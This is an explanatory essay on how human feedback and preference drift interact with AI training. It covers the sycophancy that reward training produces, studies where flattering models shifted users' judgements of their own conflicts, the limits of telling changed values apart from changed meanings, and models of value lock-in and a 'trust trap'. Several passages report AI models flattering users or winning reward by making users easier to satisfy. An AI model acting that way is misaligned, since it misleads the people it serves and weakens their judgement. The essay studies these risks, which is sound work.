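A slight preference for agreement among raters can make a trained model much more sycophantic. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia showing that sycophancy grows if replies that endorse the user's belief get a higher average reward than other replies. Suppose raters choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2, and the starting model agrees with users half the time. Under the KL penalty described earlier, the trained model agrees 60% of the time when λ is 0.5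 and 88% of the time when λ is 0.1.

Developers have drawn different conclusions about using such feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots already in public use, found in a small study that models predicting thumbs-up or continued conversation agreed closely with the main reward model. The developers still judged them unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer and not to a clarifying question before it, which taught the reward model to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. They also gave it at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The developers now use these predictions only as extra scores when ranking several candidate replies. This probably reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because Shapira and colleagues' result also applies to picking the best of several samples.

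*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that, for a video recommender, direct feedback reflects what users really prefer and is harder to exploit than a reward model's predictions. In a live test, training on direct feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on the reward model. Direct feedback avoids errors in predicting what people will watch, but longer watch time doesn't show that they are better off or that their tastes have stayed the same.

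### What flattery does to later judgements

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

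The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the disapproving model. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In the endorsing model's group, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% in the other group.

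Across the experiments, people rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. When people believed a reply came from an AI rather than a person, they trusted it less, but it affected their judgement just as much.

The study had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving model making people more apologetic. The researchers also set the models up to endorse or disapprove, so the experiments show how flattery affects people, but not that training produces it. We know from Meta's hearts and, less directly, from the GPT-4o update that training on user feedback can make a model more flattering. Together, these findings make it likely that such training can change what users believe about their own conduct.

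Cheng and colleagues measured people's views of their own conflict and of the replies they had just read, but not how they would rate other replies afterwards. The results therefore don't show that reading such replies changes what users will approve of later. Someone who has become more confident that they were right might rate a critical reply lower next time, but only because they think the criticism is mistaken. They could still want honest advice as much as before.

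In its first account, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would penalise flattery that users come to regret, but it could also reward a model for making users easier to satisfy, just as real-time reward favoured converting Bob when the period was long enough.

A company could look for such a change by extending an experiment like Meta's. After several months, it could move users of the affectionate version to the plain one and compare them with users who had the plain version all along. If the switched users still gave fewer hearts to the same kinds of replies after the novelty of the switch had worn off, the affectionate version would probably have changed how they rate.

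## Can a change of values be told apart from noise or a change of meaning?

Suppose a company ran that test, and people who had used the affectionate chatbot for months gave the plain version fewer hearts than other users. They may now want more affection. Or they may want the same things as before but read a plain reply as cold, as people do when a friend who usually gushes sends one line. Because hearts are rare, some of the difference may also be noise.

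A company that only wants to predict hearts can retrain without knowing which of these happened. But someone has to know what changed to judge whether the change should count, or to notice that retraining has discarded something people still care about.

### Why more comparisons don't help

Let r be the value people place on an output under the conventions that held before a launch, and let h be whatever a later context adds to it or takes away. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

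log-odds of choosing A over B = (r(A) + h(A)) − (r(B) + h(B))

In the apology example, h is zero by definition before the launch, and the long letter leads by 1. The fall from 73% to 50% means this lead disappeared, either because people stopped caring about effort (a change in r) or because length stopped indicating it (a change in h). Any mixture of the two fits these percentages equally well.

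The same is true for any numbers. For any other reward r′, we can define h′ = r + h − r′. Then r′ + h′ equals r + h for every output, so both accounts predict the same choices between every pair, and collecting more comparisons would not help us tell them apart.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each pair of responses like a medical treatment and the rater's choice like its outcome. They reach a related limit, that comparisons can't separate the effects of two features that always occur together in the texts. A worldwide launch creates a similar problem, because every later rater has lived through the change in conventions as well as any change in values.

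*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the most general version of the problem. It splits behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", the procedure by which a person turns the reward into actions. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Someone who always picks long letters may like them and choose well, or hate them and choose as badly as possible. Favouring simple explanations doesn't settle which is true, because reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation that is about as simple.

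They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" that it can't get from observation. The task isn't hopeless, because people often agree about when someone has acted against their own interests, so they must already share such assumptions. A company has to state the assumptions it uses and, where possible, check them.

### How often people change their answers anyway

Noise is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can ask the same person the same question again. Suppose raters split 50–50 between the two apologies. If they all chose by tossing a coin, each will give the same answer again only half the time. If half of them firmly prefer the long letter and half the short one, they will repeat their answers every time.

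In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this with moral judgements. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list and years of life to be gained. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six cases appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions.

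The researchers measured two kinds of stability. One, response stability, is the share of times a person gave their most common answer to a repeated case. A person who saw a case ten times and chose the same patient eight times scores 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the facts favored different patients.

Model stability is about whether the rule behind a person's answers stays the same. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then measured how often the models from two sessions agreed on new cases, correcting for chance. If two models agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew.

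| Answers to repeated cases | Model of the person's choices | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They began with fairly simple rules and relied increasingly on the fact that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They simplified in the same way, from a more complex start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept weighing many facts, with little change |
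| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept weighing many facts but changed the weights considerably |

Models that predicted people's choices made more errors for the group with both kinds of instability than for the fully stable group. The difference was 16 percentage points for a neural network trained on each person separately and 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together. The language model was less accurate than the neural network for all groups.

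Even these detailed records don't show why anyone changed. People who came to rely on one fact may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they thought mattered. Keswani and colleagues would want an AI system to ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but they conclude that choices alone can't distinguish the two.

Nobody in the study used an AI system between sessions, so it measures ordinary instability but not the effect of deployment. The sessions also spanned only about eight days, and the participants were laypeople judging invented patients. If people are equally inconsistent before and after a launch, their inconsistency can't move a large group from 73% to 50%. Inconsistency matters more for a personal assistant, which may have only one reversed choice from a user and no way to predict whether they would reverse it again the next day. Many participants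 also simplified their rules without any launch, so a company that questions the same panel repeatedly needs a comparison group.

Response times offer another check on noise. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a standard psychological model in which evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one option. The paper proves that a learner of the kind it studies can't adapt to every new set of human preferences from choices alone, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. In this model, if half the raters favour the long apology by 3 and half favour the short one by 3, they answer about 40% faster on average than raters with no preference. But evidence builds up at rate r + h, so raters who have stopped caring about effort take exactly as long as raters who can no longer infer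 it.

### Data that could separate values from meaning

Each of the following kinds of data could help to separate values from meaning, and each needs an assumption.

| Extra data | What it can show | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged anchor items | Whether people judge a fully described case differently from before | They understand the description as they did before, and judge it by the standard they use elsewhere |
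| Raters not exposed to the system | Whether the system caused the change | Both groups would otherwise have changed alike, and the system doesn't reach the unexposed group indirectly |
| Experimental variation of the context | How far a rating depends on what raters know about an output's origin | Raters believe what they are told, and hearing it doesn't change what they value |
| Stated reasons | Which feature a rater responded to | Raters know their own reasons, and the words they use keep their meaning |

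Health researchers have worked on this problem for decades under the name response shift, because patients' standards can change during an illness. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, distinguish changes in a patient's internal standards, values, and definition of what they are rating. A patient who lowers their pain rating from 6 to 4 out of 10 may be in less pain, or may be rating the same pain lower after experiencing worse pain.

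A useful anchor item has to fix the facts behind a text as well as its wording, for example by saying that a friend spent an evening writing the letter. The wording of the two apologies stayed the same, but what they indicated had changed. Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, tried something similar with 100 patients who had multiple sclerosis or psoriasis. The patients rated 16 descriptions of invented people, and 93 of them rated the same descriptions again three to six months later. Each patient's two ratings agreed poorly, but the average rating changed significantly for only three descriptions. Having the patients explain their thinking aloud didn't reveal whether their way of judging had changed.

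Such fluctuations would largely average out in a big panel, so anchors seem better suited to detecting a shift in a population than in one person. But anchors still depend on people reading the descriptions the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions about anchors in the table across eight countries in Africa and Asia, and found that neither held between countries. The assumptions might also fail when comparing a community before and after a major technology arrives.

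Asking several related questions can also help. *Response shift after coronary revascularization* fits a statistical model that links patients' answers to an underlying state of health. If the typical answer to one question changes while the underlying state does not, this counts as a changed standard. If a question becomes more or less closely tied to the underlying state, this counts as changed priorities, and if the questions group together differently, as a changed concept. The company could ask separately about warmth, effort and sincerity. But if the meanings of all the questions shifted together, the shift would look like a real change in the underlying state.

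**Unexposed raters.** A treatment can change the standards patients use to report its results. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a 155-patient trial in which changed standards made patients' depression look worse after treatment than it was, so the treatment seemed less effective. The shift was larger after psychotherapy than after medication. *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* therefore looks for response shift in treatment and control groups separately. A company could do the same with users and non-users, although the apology assistant affects both. Even a perfect control group would show only that the launch changed the ratings, not whether values or meanings had changed.

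**Varying the context.** Experimenters can change what raters know about a letter without changing its text. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls anything that affects ratings but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context", and this kind of experiment makes part of it visible. For example, researchers could tell raters that the friend wrote one of two long apologies and the assistant wrote the other. Raters who still value effort would prefer the friend's letter even after the launch.

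This seems the most informative design for the apology example, but on its own it measures only how h differs between contexts. To recover r, someone has to decide in which context h is zero. The context with full information about the sender's effort is a sensible choice, but choosing it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Asking raters about effort also helps only while they still think one sender is more likely to have made an effort than the other. The long letter's original lead of 1 was the value of effort, 2, multiplied by 0.5, the difference in how likely each sender was to have made an effort. If the launch had cut that difference to 0.25, the lead would have fallen to 0.5. The company could then have asked raters how likely each sender was to have made an effort, and divided 0.5 by 0.25 to recover the value of 2. Once the difference reaches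 0, ordinary comparisons contain no information about how much anyone values effort.

Asking people why they chose is easier than running an experiment, and it can work well when the problem is an accidental correlation. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a box large enough for some toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward model may learn to prefer red. If the annotator adds "because it picks up the large box", the method trains the reward model to predict the choice from features related to that reason. On robot tasks where the correlations changed, this made reward models up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines.

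But the method uses a fixed language model to convert reasons into numbers. "Because it's more sincere" would therefore give the learner the same numbers every year, even if raters had started to call different letters sincere.

People may also not know their reasons. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 annotators to choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly replaced the chosen response with the rejected one. Annotators missed the swap 91% of the time, and some justified the swapped text in detail. One had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet. Other explanations still matched the original choice, so people sometimes remembered what they had chosen without noticing the swap.

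The annotators were judging unfamiliar texts and had little at stake, whereas someone who has just received an apology from a friend may well know what they liked about it. Still, a stated reason is weak evidence by itself. Asking for one can also change the preference it is meant to measure. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who defended a choice they hadn't made carried it over into later choices.

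### What drift detectors detect

Recent methods for handling changing preferences mostly treat a change in ratings as a change in values. *PEARL* (2026), which adapts a system when some of its users change, tests this by gradually replacing a user's reward with its reverse:

new reward = (1 − α) × original reward + α × reversed reward

As α rises from 0 to 1, the user comes to like what they used to dislike. The simulation has no separate term for meaning, so a system that succeeds in it has been shown to follow a change, but not to tell what changed. *Drift* (2025) describes each user by a set of interpretable attributes and claims that this makes it possible to track preference shifts in real time. In the case of apologies, such a record might show that length had stopped mattering, but it would look the same whether people had stopped caring about effort or had stopped inferring it from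 length.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for cases where a reward model reverses its ranking after a rewording that keeps the content. It assumes that people's own ranking hasn't changed, so it can find a fault in the reward model but not a shift in the raters' preferences.

Written feedback is more promising. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an ideal judgement as a list of qualities, such as accuracy and politeness, each with a weight. Both the weights and the quality scores depend on the context, so a designer can't assume that a changed weight is a change in values and a changed score is a change in meaning. The designer also can't tell which one changed from an overall rating that multiplies them, just as a lead of 0 didn't show which factor had fallen. Critiques written before and after a launch might reveal which, though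 the same doubts about stated reasons apply.

Better performance with reasons doesn't prove that a system has learned the right ones either. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding reasons to comparisons raised the share of blind judgements in the system's favour from 33% to 65% in one setting. A version with a regularizer (a constraint on the learned reward) but no reasons did about as well, at 68%, though only three annotators took part.

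### When there are not two things to separate

All these designs assume that raters have some view of an apology that the context then modifies. On the constitutive view, concepts such as sincerity don't exist apart from a practice. The sincerity of a letter that a friend edited but didn't draft can be judged only within some custom, just as a handshake can be judged only within some custom of greeting. Setting h to zero would then just mean choosing one practice as the standard. Coyne similarly suggests that annotators who have authority may be "defining a new standard altogether". If so, their new answers would not be better or worse measurements of something that existed before.

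The best reply is to measure change relative to a particular practice and give up on a value that is independent of all practices. People who remember the old customs can judge the edited letter by both the old customs and the new ones. If they call it insincere by the old customs and sincere by the new ones, the standard has changed. Researchers can then ask whether these people miss the old customs, which is a question about values that the change of standard doesn't answer.

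This works only while people remember. Health researchers sometimes ask patients after treatment to re-rate how they were before it. Sébille and colleagues warn that the answers depend on accurate recall and on patients' own theories about how they must have changed. A company would do better to collect judgements of unusual cases, including edited letters, before it launches the assistant. Later raters who grew up with the assistant could study those records, but they would be judging by customs they had never lived under.

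The objection is also limited. How many years of life a kidney would add doesn't depend on custom, so someone who gives those years more weight hasn't changed what a year of life is. Even where a value and its meaning can't be separated, repeating questions can still show whether a rater's view is settled, because that test doesn't require a definition of sincerity.

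## Should a system hold to old feedback or follow the new?

A company often has to act before it knows why its raters' judgments changed. It can keep the old reward model and risk value lock-in, as when an assistant that maximised Bob's initial reward kept him a conspiracy theorist. Or it can train on the new ratings and risk approving changes in people that its own product caused. Retraining until the model is performatively stable doesn't remove the second risk, because the product may have created the standards that the stable model fits.

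Tomašev and colleagues built a mathematical model of lock-in. Their results favour following the new feedback, though less clearly than they first appear to.

### A user, an assistant and a moving target

The model represents a person's values as a point, V, and the assistant's estimate of those values, learned from the user, as a second point, M. A third point, E, represents the values that would serve the person best under present conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call E the environment, and it moves when, for example, a population ages or an economy industrialises. Their simulations follow 1,000 pairs of users and assistants in 60 dimensions, but one dimension is enough to explain the result.

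At each step, the assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards the user's current values:

change in M = l × (V − M)

The user's values change for two main reasons:

change in V = a × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

Here l is the assistant's learning rate, w is the rate at which the user learns from the environment, and a is the strength with which the assistant pulls the user towards its estimate. The full model adds a pull towards the user's neighbours and some random exploration. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "alignment strength" for a, but it measures influence rather than quality of service, because they assume that the assistant carries out requests equally faithfully whatever the value of a.

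Suppose the environment drifts in one direction at a constant speed. Eventually the user and the assistant move at that speed too, each some distance behind. The assistant's estimate moves at the drift speed only if l × (V − M) equals the drift speed, so

user's lead over the assistant = drift speed / l

The assistant therefore pulls the user back by a × drift speed / l at each step. To keep up, the user has to learn fast enough to cancel this pull and still move at the drift speed, which means that w × (E − V) = drift speed × (1 + a/l). Dividing by w gives

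user's lag behind the environment = (a + l) / (l × w) × drift speed

The paper's default settings are 0.1 for l, 0.05 for w and 0.002 per step for the drift.

| Assistant's pull, a | User's lag behind the environment | The same lag in steps | User's lead over the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 120 | 0.02 |

With a pull of 0.5, the user is six times as far behind the environment as with no pull. But the assistant is equally close to the user in both cases, so the user can't tell from its behaviour that they have fallen further behind.

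The effect is smaller when the drift changes direction. Tomašev and colleagues treat the lag under constant drift as a lower bound, but in their simulations the environment takes each step in a random direction, so the steps partly cancel. With the same step size, this random drift alone would typically leave a user about 0.006 behind with no pull and 0.015 behind with a pull of 0.5. The pull then more than doubles the lag, instead of multiplying it by six as it does under constant drift.

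### Shocks and the trust trap

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes, in which the environment moved by 0.8 in a single step. They counted the steps until users' average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Utility measures how well users' values and their assistants' estimates fit the environment. Recovery took longer when the pull was stronger, and much longer when a was above 0.25 and l was below 0.1.

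After a larger shock of 1.5, a population with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with a pull of 0.5 remained far from the new environment. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second population as trapped, but they also prove that the effect of any single shock eventually dies away in this model, and the simulation ended only 120 steps after the shock. With the default learning rates, the remaining distance eventually halves about every 90 steps at a pull of 0.5, every 30 at 0.1 and every 14 with no pull. A step has no fixed length, so we can't convert these figures into real time.

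Users in the model keep relying on an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this the trust trap. It arises because the probability that someone uses the assistant depends only on the gap between the two of them:

probability of use = exp(−5 × (V − M)²)

At a gap of 0.02, people would use the assistant 99.8% of the time, however far the user has fallen behind the environment. A sycophantic assistant can keep use high even when the gap is large, because it hides the gap. At a gap of 0.5, people would use an honest assistant 29% of the time, but they would use a sycophantic one 88% of the time if it hid nine tenths of the penalty in the exponent. The experiments in which people trusted a flattering assistant more give this part of the model some support.

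The trap is worse when people also learn about the world through the assistant. If half of a user's perception of the environment is the assistant's estimate, the lag at a pull of 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

### What the model assumes about change

Tomašev and colleagues prove that under constant drift, any increase in a fixed pull, a, makes the total error larger, so the best pull is zero. This follows almost directly from the set-up. Users learn towards E, which is by definition the best place to be, and the assistant's estimate always trails behind them. Since a only pulls users towards that estimate, a stronger pull can't help them.

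The researchers acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish adaptive change from harmful change. They give the erosion of human rights protections as a case where holding to older preferences might protect people. If the drift is harmful, the strongest pull in the table is best because it keeps the user furthest from the new environment.

Even then, the pull only delays the change. A user with a pull of 0.5 reaches each point on the path 100 steps later than a user with no pull, because the assistant's estimate drifts too. The delay is useful if people notice the change and stop it in that time. Only an assistant that never updates can hold a user near the old values indefinitely. With l at 0 and a at 0.5, the user follows about 9% of any change, good or bad.

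The basic model also assumes that AI has no effect on the environment. One extension relaxes this by letting institutions adjust towards the population's average values at a rate k. The environment then moves more slowly than the outside forces alone would move it:

speed = outside drift speed / (1 + (k/w) × (1 + a/l))

If k is 0.05, the environment moves at half the outside speed with no pull, a third with a pull of 0.1 and a seventh with a pull of 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". It also makes the problem harder to detect. At a pull of 0.5, users are only 0.034 behind the environment instead of 0.24, because their slowness has slowed the environment as well. Someone who measured only this gap would think the problem was small, even though the environment was moving at a seventh of the outside speed.

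In this extension, assistants can slow a change that began elsewhere, but they can't start one. The apology assistant may start one by changing people's idea of a sincere apology. To cover this case, the model would need a term for how using the assistant changes E. A user's lag would then no longer show that something was wrong with them. Someone who still expects friends to write their own apologies is behind the new standard, but may have good reason to be. The formula would still rate whoever adapts fastest as best off, even if people had adopted the standard without considering it.

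The model therefore gives a good reason to worry about assistants that hold people to old values without anyone noticing, but it doesn't show that a system should follow a change in values that the system itself caused.

### The case for holding on

People gave the old feedback before the system could influence them, and no later feedback can have this advantage. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) considers the usual protections against contaminated training data, such as keeping data from before AI, filtering out machine-written text and commissioning new work from people. It argues that these can keep the data clean but can't make people's behaviour independent of AI again. A company that deletes its pre-launch ratings therefore can't replace them. But those ratings show how people judged the world as it was then, and nobody can now find out how people uninfluenced by the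 system would judge the present one.

Holding to old feedback can also be easier to reverse than following the new. A company that wrongly keeps an old reward model can retrain it next month, because people will still have their new views. But if the company wrongly follows a change in views, it may help establish that change until few people remember the alternative. This argument is weaker when the assistant strongly influences people's views, because it may prevent them from forming the ones that would have shown the company its mistake.

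Learning quickly from users also carries a risk. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, a higher learning rate always reduces the lag as long as there is some pull. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, a system that gives its users' beliefs more weight is more likely to lock in a false belief. The results differ because Tomašev and colleagues give each user a separate assistant and have the environment keep correcting the user at a steady rate, while Qiu and colleagues have a single system repeat everyone's pooled beliefs back to them.

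Qiu and colleagues also simulated this loop with 100 agents, all running on the same small language model, that repeatedly consulted an authority that had learned its views from them. The agents began in two camps over the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and after 200 rounds nearly all held similar views. People might hold on to their disagreements more stubbornly than copies of one language model, and the evidence from real ChatGPT conversations is only preliminary. Still, a chatbot that learns from everyone's pooled ratings is closer to Qiu and colleagues' model, while a personal assistant with its own record of one user is closer to the other.

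### Changing slowly without holding people back

A company can set how quickly a system updates its estimate of people's values separately from how strongly the system pushes people toward that estimate. When the pull, a, is 0, the learning rate, l, cancels out of the lag formula, so the user is 0.04 behind the environment however slowly the assistant learns. If l is 0.01, the assistant falls 0.2 behind the user, who then has a better chance of noticing, and the probability of use drops to 82%. With a pull of 0.5, the same learning rate would eventually put the user about 2 behind the environment. A slow system is therefore much safer if it doesn't try to influence people, although any task it does without supervision will follow their older values.

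The simplest way to slow a system down is to limit how far each update can move its scores. In the apology example, the reward gap between the long and short letters should fall from 1 to 0 to match the new ratings. With a limit of 0.25 per quarter, this takes a year. The assistant keeps favouring long letters in the meantime, but the company has several chances to ask whether people still care about effort. The limit achieves little if nobody asks, and it doesn't stop a change slower than the limit. Kanwal and Tran propose a different limit, bounded influence, which applies to changes in people's preferences rather than in the system's estimate of them.

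Tomašev and colleagues prefer a system that weakens its pull on the user when the user is far from the environment and restores it when the user has caught up. Weakening the pull alone can backfire, because once it recovers, the assistant's old estimate starts to draw the user back. Raising the learning rate at the same time largely avoids this in simulation. But to make either adjustment, the assistant has to know how far the user is from the best values, and an assistant that knew this would hardly need to learn values from the user. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals.

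Another option is to ask people again on a schedule. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) observes that researchers typically survey each participant's moral preferences once, which is reasonable only if the answers are stable. In three of four tests in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, models trained on one session became less accurate over later sessions for the least stable participants.

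In the drift example, an assistant that copied the user's values every 20 steps, and did nothing in between, would be 0.02 behind the user on average, the same as an assistant that updates continuously with l at 0.1. But a schedule produces a dated set of answers each time, whereas a continuous learner that saves no history has only its latest estimate. With the dated sets, the company can compare people's old and new answers and ask which should count.

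This comparison could help distinguish a considered change of mind from an answer given out of tiredness, since a participant who was tired may disown the later answer. It helps less when the product has changed someone's view, because that person will probably endorse the new answer. In that case, the company would need to ask people who have used the product very little the same question.

### Written principles

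A company can also write down the standards it wants a system to follow and revise them openly. The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models to critique and revise their own answers using a written constitution, instead of relying solely on human feedback (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company also uses the document to create training data and rank responses. The first version appeared in May 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Anthropic replaced it in January 2026, partly because Claude had trouble applying the company's guidelines to new situations.

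Anyone can compare two published versions of a written document and object to a change, which is much harder with two versions of a reward model. The document can also keep some standards fixed while others change. Claude's constitution includes a hard constraint against helping with biological weapons, and a change in what people consider tactful is no reason to loosen it.

But the way a model applies a principle can change while the text stays the same. If the principle is to help users apologise sincerely, the model has to judge sincerity by a standard it learns largely from what people have written. Once people write and talk about apologies differently, the next model may apply the same principle differently. Adding reasons and examples to the principle would reduce this problem, since reviewers could test each new model on the same cases.

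Shared principles can also make people more alike. Tomašev and colleagues add a fixed constitution to their model and consider two groups whose best values are +1 and −1. If the constitution is set at 0 and influences each assistant's estimate as strongly as its user does, the groups' values settle at +0.5 and −0.5, halfway between their best values and the constitution's. This assumes the default settings and no contact between the groups. Letting the public help write the constitution would give people a say in which values it pulls them toward, but wouldn't weaken the pull.

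### When the raters are models

Many developers now have language models do some of the rating that people used to do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 research papers from 2016 to 2024 and describes a turn towards "alignment without humans". Some of the papers treat people as unreliable about their own preferences, and others treat them as too slow or expensive to ask. The review reports that 53% of the papers treat values as static, but this figure is rough because the reviewers agreed with one another on this question only 51% of the time.

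If a company trained an AI rater before the apology assistant's launch, the rater would keep applying the judgements it learned from and score the long letter higher until somebody updated it. Repeating the comparison every year would produce much the same results, which the company could mistake for evidence that people's values were stable. Human raters' preference for the long letter fell from 73% to 50%, which gave the company a reason to ask what had happened.

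Old judgements can also pass from one AI rater to the next. If a company trains a new AI rater on the previous one's scores, the new rater learns a standard that nobody has recently endorsed. In another extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues let the assistants learn from one another. When the assistants learn much faster from one another than from their users, they become more alike, and a lasting gap opens between each assistant and its user.

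Smart and colleagues argue that replacing human annotators could close off other ways of contesting the values in a model. They don't measure this, but it is plausible. A person rating apologies can say that neither letter is acceptable, or that the instructions no longer make sense now that everyone uses an assistant. An AI rater can write objections too, but it has never received an apology, so it can't report that long letters have stopped meaning anything to it. Human annotators may have had little power, since companies write their instructions and can ignore their complaints. Even so, a company that replaces them loses a source of objections it didn't think to ask about.

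An AI rater that nobody updates can still be useful for comparison, because it applies nearly the same standard every year. A company could train one on judgements from before a launch, then each year have it and a new panel of people score the same texts. If the rater and the panel disagreed more and more about long apologies, the company would know where people's ratings had moved, though not why. It could then tell the panel how earlier raters had judged them, and ask whether the change had lost anything worth keeping.
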